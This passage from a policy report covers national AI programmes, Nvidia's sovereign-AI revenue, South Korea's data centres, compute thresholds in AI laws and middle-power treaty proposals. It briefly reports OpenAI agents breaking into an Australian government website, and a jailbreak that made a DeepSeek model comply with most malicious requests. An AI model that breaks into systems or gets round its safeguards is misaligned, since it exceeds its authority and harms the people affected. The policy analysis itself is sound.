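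One modest sign of a third group is that France's Mistral ties with Google's Gemma as the second most common base for national models, according to CNAS, although few governments have chosen Mistral recently. About half of the projects new to the index since January 2026 have no disclosed foreign partner, which suggests that countries are doing more of the work themselves. But such projects can still depend on Nvidia chips, as A.X K1 does.

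### Why Nvidia wants national programmes

Kan and colleagues argue that nobody needs open models and sovereign AI more than Nvidia does. They expect Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of new computing power, which could leave Nvidia with only two real customers, or about seven if the large cloud companies are counted separately. All but one of the seven are trying to design chips to replace Nvidia's.

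Most governments can't design their own chips, which makes them attractive customers for chipmakers. Nvidia supports free models, which create demand for its chips. Kan and colleagues compare this to Google giving away its Chrome browser, which brought more people to its search advertising.

Nvidia earned over $30 billion from what it calls sovereign AI in its 2026 fiscal year, more than three times as much as the year before and about 15 percent of its $194 billion in data-centre revenue. The money can't all have come from programmes like those in the CNAS index, because Nvidia said the growth came mainly from customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain, and neither of the index's two largest investors is on that list.

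Nvidia's broad definition of "sovereign" probably explains this. According to Patience (2026), in *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, it covers deployments where reliability, delay or regulation makes a large public cloud unsuitable, so a private company that rents out chips in France could well count. Patience also reports that sovereign revenue rose by over 80 percent year on year in the quarter announced in May 2026. Total data-centre revenue rose by 92 percent, so sovereign customers were probably not becoming a larger part of the business.

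The programmes reduce Nvidia's dependence on a few buyers. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, quotes the finance chief, Colette Kress, as expecting customers outside the largest cloud companies to provide roughly half of Nvidia's data-centre business. That group includes governments, companies and regional clouds. Kress became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that she promised continuity, so Nvidia will probably remain interested in these customers.

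A national programme can therefore give a country a stronger position with the companies that sell models but a weaker one with Nvidia, which sells the chips. While chips are scarce, each new government that wants them adds another bidder. Middle powers could avoid some of this by buying jointly, but Nvidia already has plenty of customers. Its data-centre revenue in the three months to 25 October was $107.6 billion, about five times the public money in the five programmes that Brookings would call scattered.

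### South Korea's data centres

South Korea's data-centre plan is far larger than its model programmes. It calls for 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, about 60 times that of Noetra's planned centre, and a total of 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. Kim reports that SK Group would build 5 gigawatts of the first stage, GS Group 2.4 and Naver 1.

Kan and colleagues consider the schedule aggressive but achievable, and have identified three active sites that would provide 4.4 gigawatts. But SK Telecom (2026), which leads SK Group's part, plans to activate its 5 gigawatts in stages starting in 2029. Much less than 8.4 gigawatts may be running by the end of 2029.

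The country's own models would use little of this capacity. If each of the 10,000 chips for Frontier AI needs as much power as one of Noetra's, together they will take about 50 megawatts, or 0.6 percent of the 8.4 gigawatts. Korean companies and public services will need more capacity to run models, but the developers also want foreign business. Yun (2026) describes the aim as a global AI hub that attracts foreign capital, and Kan and colleagues expect Anthropic or OpenAI to buy much of the capacity.

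Naver's site in Sejong shows how this might work. Nvidia (2026) announced plans to expand the first installation there from 55 to 200 megawatts by 2028, for use by AI companies in South Korea and the United States. The investment firm Brookfield would provide up to $9 billion and Nvidia $1 billion, according to w.media's *NAVER, Brookfield and NVIDIA expand South Korea AI infrastructure project* (2026), so Nvidia would be helping a customer pay for Nvidia equipment.

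Renting data centres to American developers would make South Korea an important host, but not a third competitor in models. Kan and colleagues see the data centres as a way to expand national AI quickly if the country ever needs to. But a Korean developer can't use the chips in an emergency if foreign tenants have leased them for ten years, so the government should reserve the right to take back a share of the capacity in return for its support.

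### American and Chinese suppliers

The United States and China also compete to supply national programmes. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, a study for the research group Augur, Mulani (2026) argues that both countries offer "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty", in which the buyer gains AI capability but becomes tied to the provider. China combines loans, computing, cloud services and applications in one package. The United States has usually sold the parts separately, but its AI exports programme is meant to change that.

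Chinese models were almost absent from national programmes before 2025. CNAS now finds them in six countries. Alibaba's Qwen is used in five (Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates), and 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its model. American models still make up three-fifths of the foreign base models that governments disclose.

A government that adapts a foreign model may stay with the supplier because its engineers know the tools and its applications are built around the model's behaviour. This tie seems fairly weak for open models, since AI Singapore has already moved its newest SEA-LION from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron. It is also unclear how much Alibaba gains when a ministry downloads a free model and runs it on Nvidia chips. Cloud services are harder to leave, because a ministry has to move its data and retrain its staff. China's shortage of advanced chips makes it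 hard for its companies to offer these services on a large scale, so the number of countries using Qwen may overstate China's influence.

Some countries take help from both China and the United States. Kazakhstan has joined China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. In terms of the health ministry example, Kazakhstan can play two foreign suppliers off against each other without a strong model of its own.

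Washington may try to stop middle powers from forming a coalition. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter, which warns that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter doesn't name China, so the warning could also apply to such a coalition. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

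### Advice to Washington

CNAS thinks Washington can't realistically expect other countries to adopt American technology at every layer, because even close allies won't accept that much dependence. It recommends that the United States become "the world's sovereign partner of choice" by helping governments build their own capability with American technology. It also wants access to that technology to be more predictable, transparent and reliable.

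This would suit many of the governments involved, which already buy American chips and mainly want to be sure of getting more. The strongest objection is that Washington can't make a believable promise after the June order against Anthropic's models, which affected even Britain. A future administration could also abandon any agreement this one makes.

Mulani also wants American technology to be more attractive than the alternatives, but he would tie permission to export chips to membership of Pax Silica. That might bring in more members, but it would also confirm that access depends on staying in favour with the United States.

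Washington would be more convincing if it provided things it can't easily take back, such as delivered chips, spare parts and the weights of good open models. It is least likely to do this with the most capable models, which it restricts for security reasons. CNAS's advice could therefore work well for chips and ordinary models but do little to reduce the fear that motivates many national programmes.

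### Evidence that would settle the question

Three kinds of evidence would help to show which view is right:

- **Base models.** If governments start to build on Korean, Swiss or Canadian models, a third group of suppliers is forming. Sales abroad by Mistral, Cohere and Upstage would be stronger evidence, because a download costs nothing.
- **Tenants and suppliers.** If American developers rent most of South Korea's new data centres, and national teams keep returning to Nvidia and Qwen, the programmes are mainly enlarging existing markets.
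- **Contracts.** Researchers could compare the prices and guarantees that similar countries get from the same American company, with and without a national model. They would need to allow for each country's size and relations with Washington.

If all of these stay the same over the next few years, the programmes were probably too small to matter internationally. More than one view could prove right. South Korea, for example, might sell models to its neighbours while renting most of its data centres to Americans.

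### Racing and the spread of power

More developers could make AI more dangerous by pressuring the leaders to release models before testing them properly. How much pressure a newcomer adds depends mostly on how close it is to the leaders. If the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind, an American developer worried about China can delay a release by a few months without losing its lead. A Korean model that is further behind does not shorten the delay that is possible, and American developers have closer rivals at home.

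The pressure may be greater on developers that are behind. A team facing elimination from South Korea's tournament, where safety earns few of the points, has good reason to spend its last month on performance rather than safety. Neglecting safety in this way matters little while stronger models are freely available, but it would be a bad habit for a programme near the frontier.

Supporters of having more AI developers worry about the concentration of power. Brookings warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI could turn into political "subordination", in which other countries remain formally independent but cannot control the systems they rely on. Having several capable developers in the world would give these countries alternatives.

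A national model too weak to speed up the AI race can still keep a hospital running or improve the terms of a contract, but it can't do much to restrain a government with far better AI. An allied project costing $500 billion might be strong enough to do so, but because of that strength, the leaders would have to treat it as a rival. It would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities and add another party to any agreement to slow AI development.

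Stanford FSI finds that debates about sovereignty rarely consider catastrophic risks that all countries share. Middle powers have more influence over these risks than their models alone give them, because the leading developers need Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory. Even without a frontier model, the governments that control those supplies could require safety testing and access for their own companies in return.

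## What the programmes mean for AI rules built around American developers

The AI safety rules now in force apply mainly to a few American companies. No national model whose training compute is known used enough to trigger the strictest rules. This matters little while these models are many months behind the frontier, but South Korea and Japan plan to buy enough chips to reach the compute thresholds within a few years.

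### How much rests on a few companies

In the United States, individual states set the binding rules. California, New York and Illinois require the most advanced developers to disclose information about their models, publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's plan for measuring dangerous capabilities and limiting the harm they could do. The major developers already had such plans before California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, made them compulsory.

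California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published and to summarise its risk assessments whenever it deploys a new frontier model. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that they dropped independent audits, excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.

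Proposals in Congress concern the same companies. A 269-page House bill from June 2026 would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also override state laws.

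Government testing of AI models depends largely on agreements with American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American government's AI institute test their models before release, and both have worked with its British counterpart. Neither institute can require a company in Seoul to submit its models for testing.

Export controls on chips are the only American control that affects nearly all large national programmes, because almost all of them train on Nvidia hardware. These controls limit who can train a large model, but they don't require anyone to test it. The June order against Fable 5 worked because Anthropic is an American company that runs the model on its own service, but the Commerce Department could not have made ETH Zurich withdraw Apertus.

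### Where the legal thresholds are

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act all use training compute to determine which models need the most oversight. A developer can estimate that compute before training begins.

| Law | Compute trigger (operations) | Other conditions | Highest fine | A.X K1's compute as a share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" rules | 10²⁵ | None, though a developer can contest the label | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 20% |
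| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | For the main duties, annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | 2% |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety duties | 10²⁶ | The most advanced technology, and a risk of serious and widespread harm | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 2% |

A.X K1 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it is well below all three thresholds. SK Telecom easily meets California's revenue test, but this has no effect unless the model also meets the compute test. Among the national models with known compute figures, Apertus comes closest to a threshold. The extra training for version 1.5 brings its larger model to at least 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about three quarters of the EU's threshold.

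Mistral may already have crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI estimated that training Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The newer Mistral Large 3 has only 41 billion active parameters, so it would have needed more than 40 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

The EU's threshold is less rigid than the other two because the Commission can add smaller models to the list if they are unusually capable or widely used. In California, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short transparency report and report incidents, but only large developers need a safety framework.

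According to ZDNet Korea, South Korea's law applies only if a model meets all three conditions. Developers must then assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents and submit the results to the science minister. The law can apply to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

When the law took effect in January 2026, the Korean government believed that no model in the world met the conditions, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Yet Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's compute at five times the law's threshold. The ministry must have either doubted such estimates or decided that Grok 4 did not meet one of the other conditions. If it decided the latter, the law's reach depends more on the ministry's judgement than on the compute threshold. The ministry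 has also promised not to investigate or penalise anyone for at least a year.

### What the EU asks of smaller and open models

A model below 10²⁵ operations still has duties in the EU. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A.X K1 is about 20 times over that line. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must:

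- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Open models are exempt from the first two duties if their weights and architecture are public and their licence lets anyone use, change and share them. A.X K1's Apache licence should qualify. Cohere's non-commercial licence for Command A would not, and Kimi K3's terms for large hosting companies probably wouldn't either. A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption.

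The required summary of training content is a modest demand because a developer can write it without publishing the data. It could still be uncomfortable for companies that release weights but disclose almost nothing about their training text.

Most teams that adapt foreign models have lighter duties. Under the guidelines, a team takes on a provider's duties if its changes to a model use more than about a third of the original training compute. Latam-GPT's developers added 300 billion tokens to a base that Meta had trained on about 15 trillion, so they used about 2 percent of the original compute.

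California's law leaves a similar gap. It counts fine-tuning towards a model's total computing power, but defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A team that lightly adapted a future open model that had reached the threshold would probably have no duties under the law, even if its changes stopped the model refusing harmful requests.

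### What developers outside the United States have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, define intolerable levels of risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Six of the 20 came from outside the United States and China: Cohere, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, and the Emirati organisations G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, the three companies left in South Korea's tournament, were not among the 20.

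Naver published its framework in June 2024, and Cohere and G42 had published theirs by February 2025. Naver planned to assess its most advanced models every three months, or sooner after a large jump in capability. The ministry disqualified Naver from its tournament under a rule unrelated to safety, and so removed a developer that had published a framework.

Europe's developers have made most of their promises through the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act that was published in July 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The first signatories included Mistral, the German company Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Domyn (which leads EUROPA) and most of the large American developers. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so most smaller European developers that sign are mainly making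 commitments on copyright and transparency. Domyn would have much more to do if EUROPA crossed the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations.

Government institutes have tested a few of these models. In a joint exercise published in 2025, institutes from several countries tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. In late 2025, South Korea's science ministry and AI Safety Institute tested Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 model. Kakao is not part of the national tournament, where safety counts for few of the points.

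Chinese developers need separate treatment because their models are much closer to the frontier and many more people build on them. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments. None was among the EU code's first signatories.

The American institute tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 without an agreement, because the weights were public. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, one of the models complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Any institute could test A.X K2 or Apertus in the same way. Testing would cost far less than training the models, and other governments would learn more from the results than from a company's promise.

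### Whether rules for the United States and China are enough

Some researchers think that governing frontier AI is mostly a matter for Washington and Beijing. The two countries have over 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the largest training runs need so many chips that inspectors could find them. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, by the same authors, adds that independent auditors can check compliance with limits on frontier model development.

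Whether a government should race or hold back can depend on how much it values racing alone. Suppose each government scores the outcome 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone scores 4, because the winner gains a lasting advantage, each government should race whatever the other does. If it scores only 2, because a rushed system might also harm the winner, each should hold back as long as it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

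The case for restraint depends on leaders fearing their own country's AI as well as their rival's, and on having a way to check compliance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in place of trust. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so he wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions.

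National programmes are too far behind to give either country a reason to abandon such a deal. They also depend on American chips, so Washington could make each large shipment conditional on the same limits and inspections.

A two-country agreement would have to cover data centres abroad. If it limited training only in the United States, a company could move the work to the United Arab Emirates or South Korea, where American developers may soon rent a great deal of capacity. The agreement would soon need the cooperation of the countries that host the chips.

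### Whether cheaper training will defeat the thresholds

A compute threshold is a guess about which models could be dangerous, and the guess gets worse as developers become more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with wide uncertainty. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with A.X K1's training compute in less than four years:

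log₂(10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10²⁴)) × 8 months ≈ 5.6 × 8 months ≈ 45 months

Some strong models are probably already below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law. If Kimi K3 has about 50 billion active parameters, for example, it would have needed over 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold in pre-training, about 12 times as many as were used for Soofi S. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but probably not enough to make the law apply to K3.

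The thresholds also don't account for abilities a developer gets from other people's models. A team can download a strong model or train on its outputs, and gain abilities that took far more computing to develop than the team used itself.

In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risk and need further laws. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

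Rules for the leading developers are still useful. These developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so testing their models gives everyone else some warning. Six months is enough time to fix many software flaws, but probably not to prepare hospitals for an engineered disease. For the warning to help, countries without frontier developers would have to act on it too.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, recommends dropping compute as a criterion in the Korean law because it does not reliably predict risk. South Korea's safety institute would instead test models after deployment and publish its findings. Testing at that stage would work for a service that a company can change or switch off, but it would come too late for an open model. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports a different proposal,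 an August bill that would let the state designate high-risk models for special oversight.

Simply lowering the thresholds would burden low-risk projects. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, SB 53's definition of a frontier model would include Apertus, a university project. A better rule would use a low threshold only to require a short test of whether a model can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers would have further duties only if their models failed, in which case the full duties would apply whatever their revenue. An institute could run the test for a university that couldn't afford it.

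### Whether middle powers can bind the leaders

If the United States and China will not restrain themselves, other countries could try to make them. Alex Amadori and colleagues set out the most ambitious plan for this in two papers from 2025. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In this race, once AI does most AI research, the leading country's AI improves fastest and its lead keeps growing. The race then ends in one of three ways: one country gains a decisive advantage over all others, humanity loses control of the AI, or a country that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

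Middle powers do badly in all three. They can't win the race themselves. Allying with a superpower, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", works only if that superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and then respects its ally's independence. National models are too weak to compete, so they hardly change this.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that middle powers could start on their own. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous AI research outside the agreed system of inspections, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence. As more countries joined, staying outside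 would become a greater disadvantage, until one superpower had reason to join and isolate the other.

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world economic output and world population. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea have over a quarter of the output but only about 9 percent of the population. India has nearly 18 percent, so its membership would be almost essential. The EU and India could just about meet both conditions on their own.

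Joining could mean giving up national programmes. Amadori and colleagues suggest using the inspection rules from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Members could keep using safe existing models, but South Korea could not train another model on the scale of A.X K1, and Frontier AI could not go ahead. MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the will to adopt its limits and that better development methods could make them less effective.

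Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that middle powers can constrain American developers at all. He calls the treaty plan an honest account of what stopping superintelligence would take, but says it has no way out and that any member would gain a lot by defecting. The United States could offer Japan or India chips and market access in return for leaving, and each would know that the others had similar offers. A heavy penalty for leaving might help, but it would also make countries slower to join.

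Leicht is also sceptical of using access to a large market as leverage. He expects American companies to call on their government whenever the EU's rules become too burdensome. He thinks this approach works best when few politicians are paying attention, which is no longer the case. He thinks middle powers should prepare for AI misuse and economic disruption instead.

Leicht is probably right about rules that would stop or seriously delay American models. Smaller demands have a better chance of succeeding. In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that its agents had broken into a government website. The government thought the disclosure inadequate and in November announced plans for compulsory incident reports, independent evaluations and a dedicated regulator, according to ZDNet Korea. The rules would apply to frontier companies that want to do business in Australia. Because they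 serve Australians directly, a government can support them without sacrificing its national interest, which Leicht fears the treaty would require.

A national model can make a demand like this more believable, because ministries would have an alternative if the government suspended a foreign service.

The chip supply chain gives a few countries more power than their markets do. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI institute, questions whether controlling a chokepoint in that chain gives a country leverage. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, could badly hurt American chipmaking, for example, but the United States could hurt ASML first because the company depends on American parts. A bill in Congress could cut off those parts if ASML does not follow American restrictions on business with China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures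 Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*.

Middle powers have less confrontational options. Forethought, a research group, advises them to keep their economic and military leverage instead of building frontier models, and to use that leverage to ensure that any American superintelligence would refuse to help crush them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as go-betweens that can delay choosing a side, adopt parts of each side's rules and help rival systems converge. Having their own models might help these countries' officials follow the technical arguments, though they would learn much of the same by testing other people's models.

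### When the regulator is also an investor

South Korea's science ministry runs the model tournament, plans to buy shares in a frontier developer and receives the safety reports under the AI Basic Act. In September its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that the country must not slow AI down. *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지"* (박, 2026) reports his argument that adjusting speed is a different matter for a country that is catching up than for a leader. Bae also wants effective brakes, but his ministry would have to decide when to use them on a model it had paid for.

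The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes the act as combining industrial promotion with basic safety duties. Since July, the act has also required public bodies to consider AI products first when they make purchases, according to Edaily.

Frontier AI could make this a practical problem. At the speed SK Telecom got from its B200s, 10,000 chips would take about 220 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and the Vera Rubin chips the ministry wants are faster. The first Korean model to meet the law's compute condition may therefore be partly state-owned. The ministry would then judge whether it met the other two. If it did, delaying the release could lower the value of the state's shares and embarrass the officials who chose the developer. The maximum fine is less than a hundred-thousandth of the planned investment, so it would not force the developer to comply.

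Other governments have milder versions of this conflict. The European Commission chose EUROPA and also enforces the AI Act. India's government is taking shares in Sarvam and Soket, and its AI safety institute belongs to the same IndiaAI Mission that funds them. Canada's AI safety institute is part of the industry department.

Public funding can also help with safety. Every national model with known figures is below the thresholds for the strictest legal rules, so a funding contract may be the only way to require a serious test. Funders can also see information that a regulator might struggle to get, as when the experts in South Korea's tournament read the teams' training logs. Governments could make part of each payment depend on safety tests, as they already do with performance.

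A body with no stake in the model should judge the results. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, where one commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it in the 1970s. A small country may not have enough experts for two strong AI agencies, but it could arrange with another country to test each other's models. Britain's institute could test the Korean model and South Korea's could test EUROPA, and both could publish their findings before the models are released. The governments would still want good relations with each other, but neither would own shares in the model it tested.

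### What would decide between the positions

Tests of models trained with relatively little compute would provide the most important evidence. If an institute found that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations gave serious help with a biological weapon, rules based on today's thresholds would have failed. Concentrating on the leaders would look much wiser if such abilities kept appearing first in models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and took years to appear in models trained with less.

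Diplomacy will show whether the two leading countries, the United States and China, can reach a deal. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' next meeting. A joint statement would prove little, but an agreement that let inspectors check large data centres would be strong evidence that the two countries can restrain each other, especially if it survived a first accusation of cheating.

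Australia may provide an early test of whether middle powers can influence American developers. In July, its government expected to introduce legislation on AI standards in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. If American developers accept independent evaluations there, it will show that a fairly small market can influence them. If they withdraw their best models, or Washington forces Australia to drop the requirement, Leicht's doubts will look justified. The treaty plan needs more than this. The first real sign of support for it would be a decision by India or the EU to accept limits on its own training.

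South Korea will test whether a state can regulate a company it has invested in. According to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026), Ha Jung-woo, who became vice chairman of the presidential AI council in August, wants a review of whether the tournament still serves its purpose and can narrow the gap with the frontier. The ministry could commit to a safety review, which would address different questions, before it chooses the Frontier AI developer, while it has no shares to protect.
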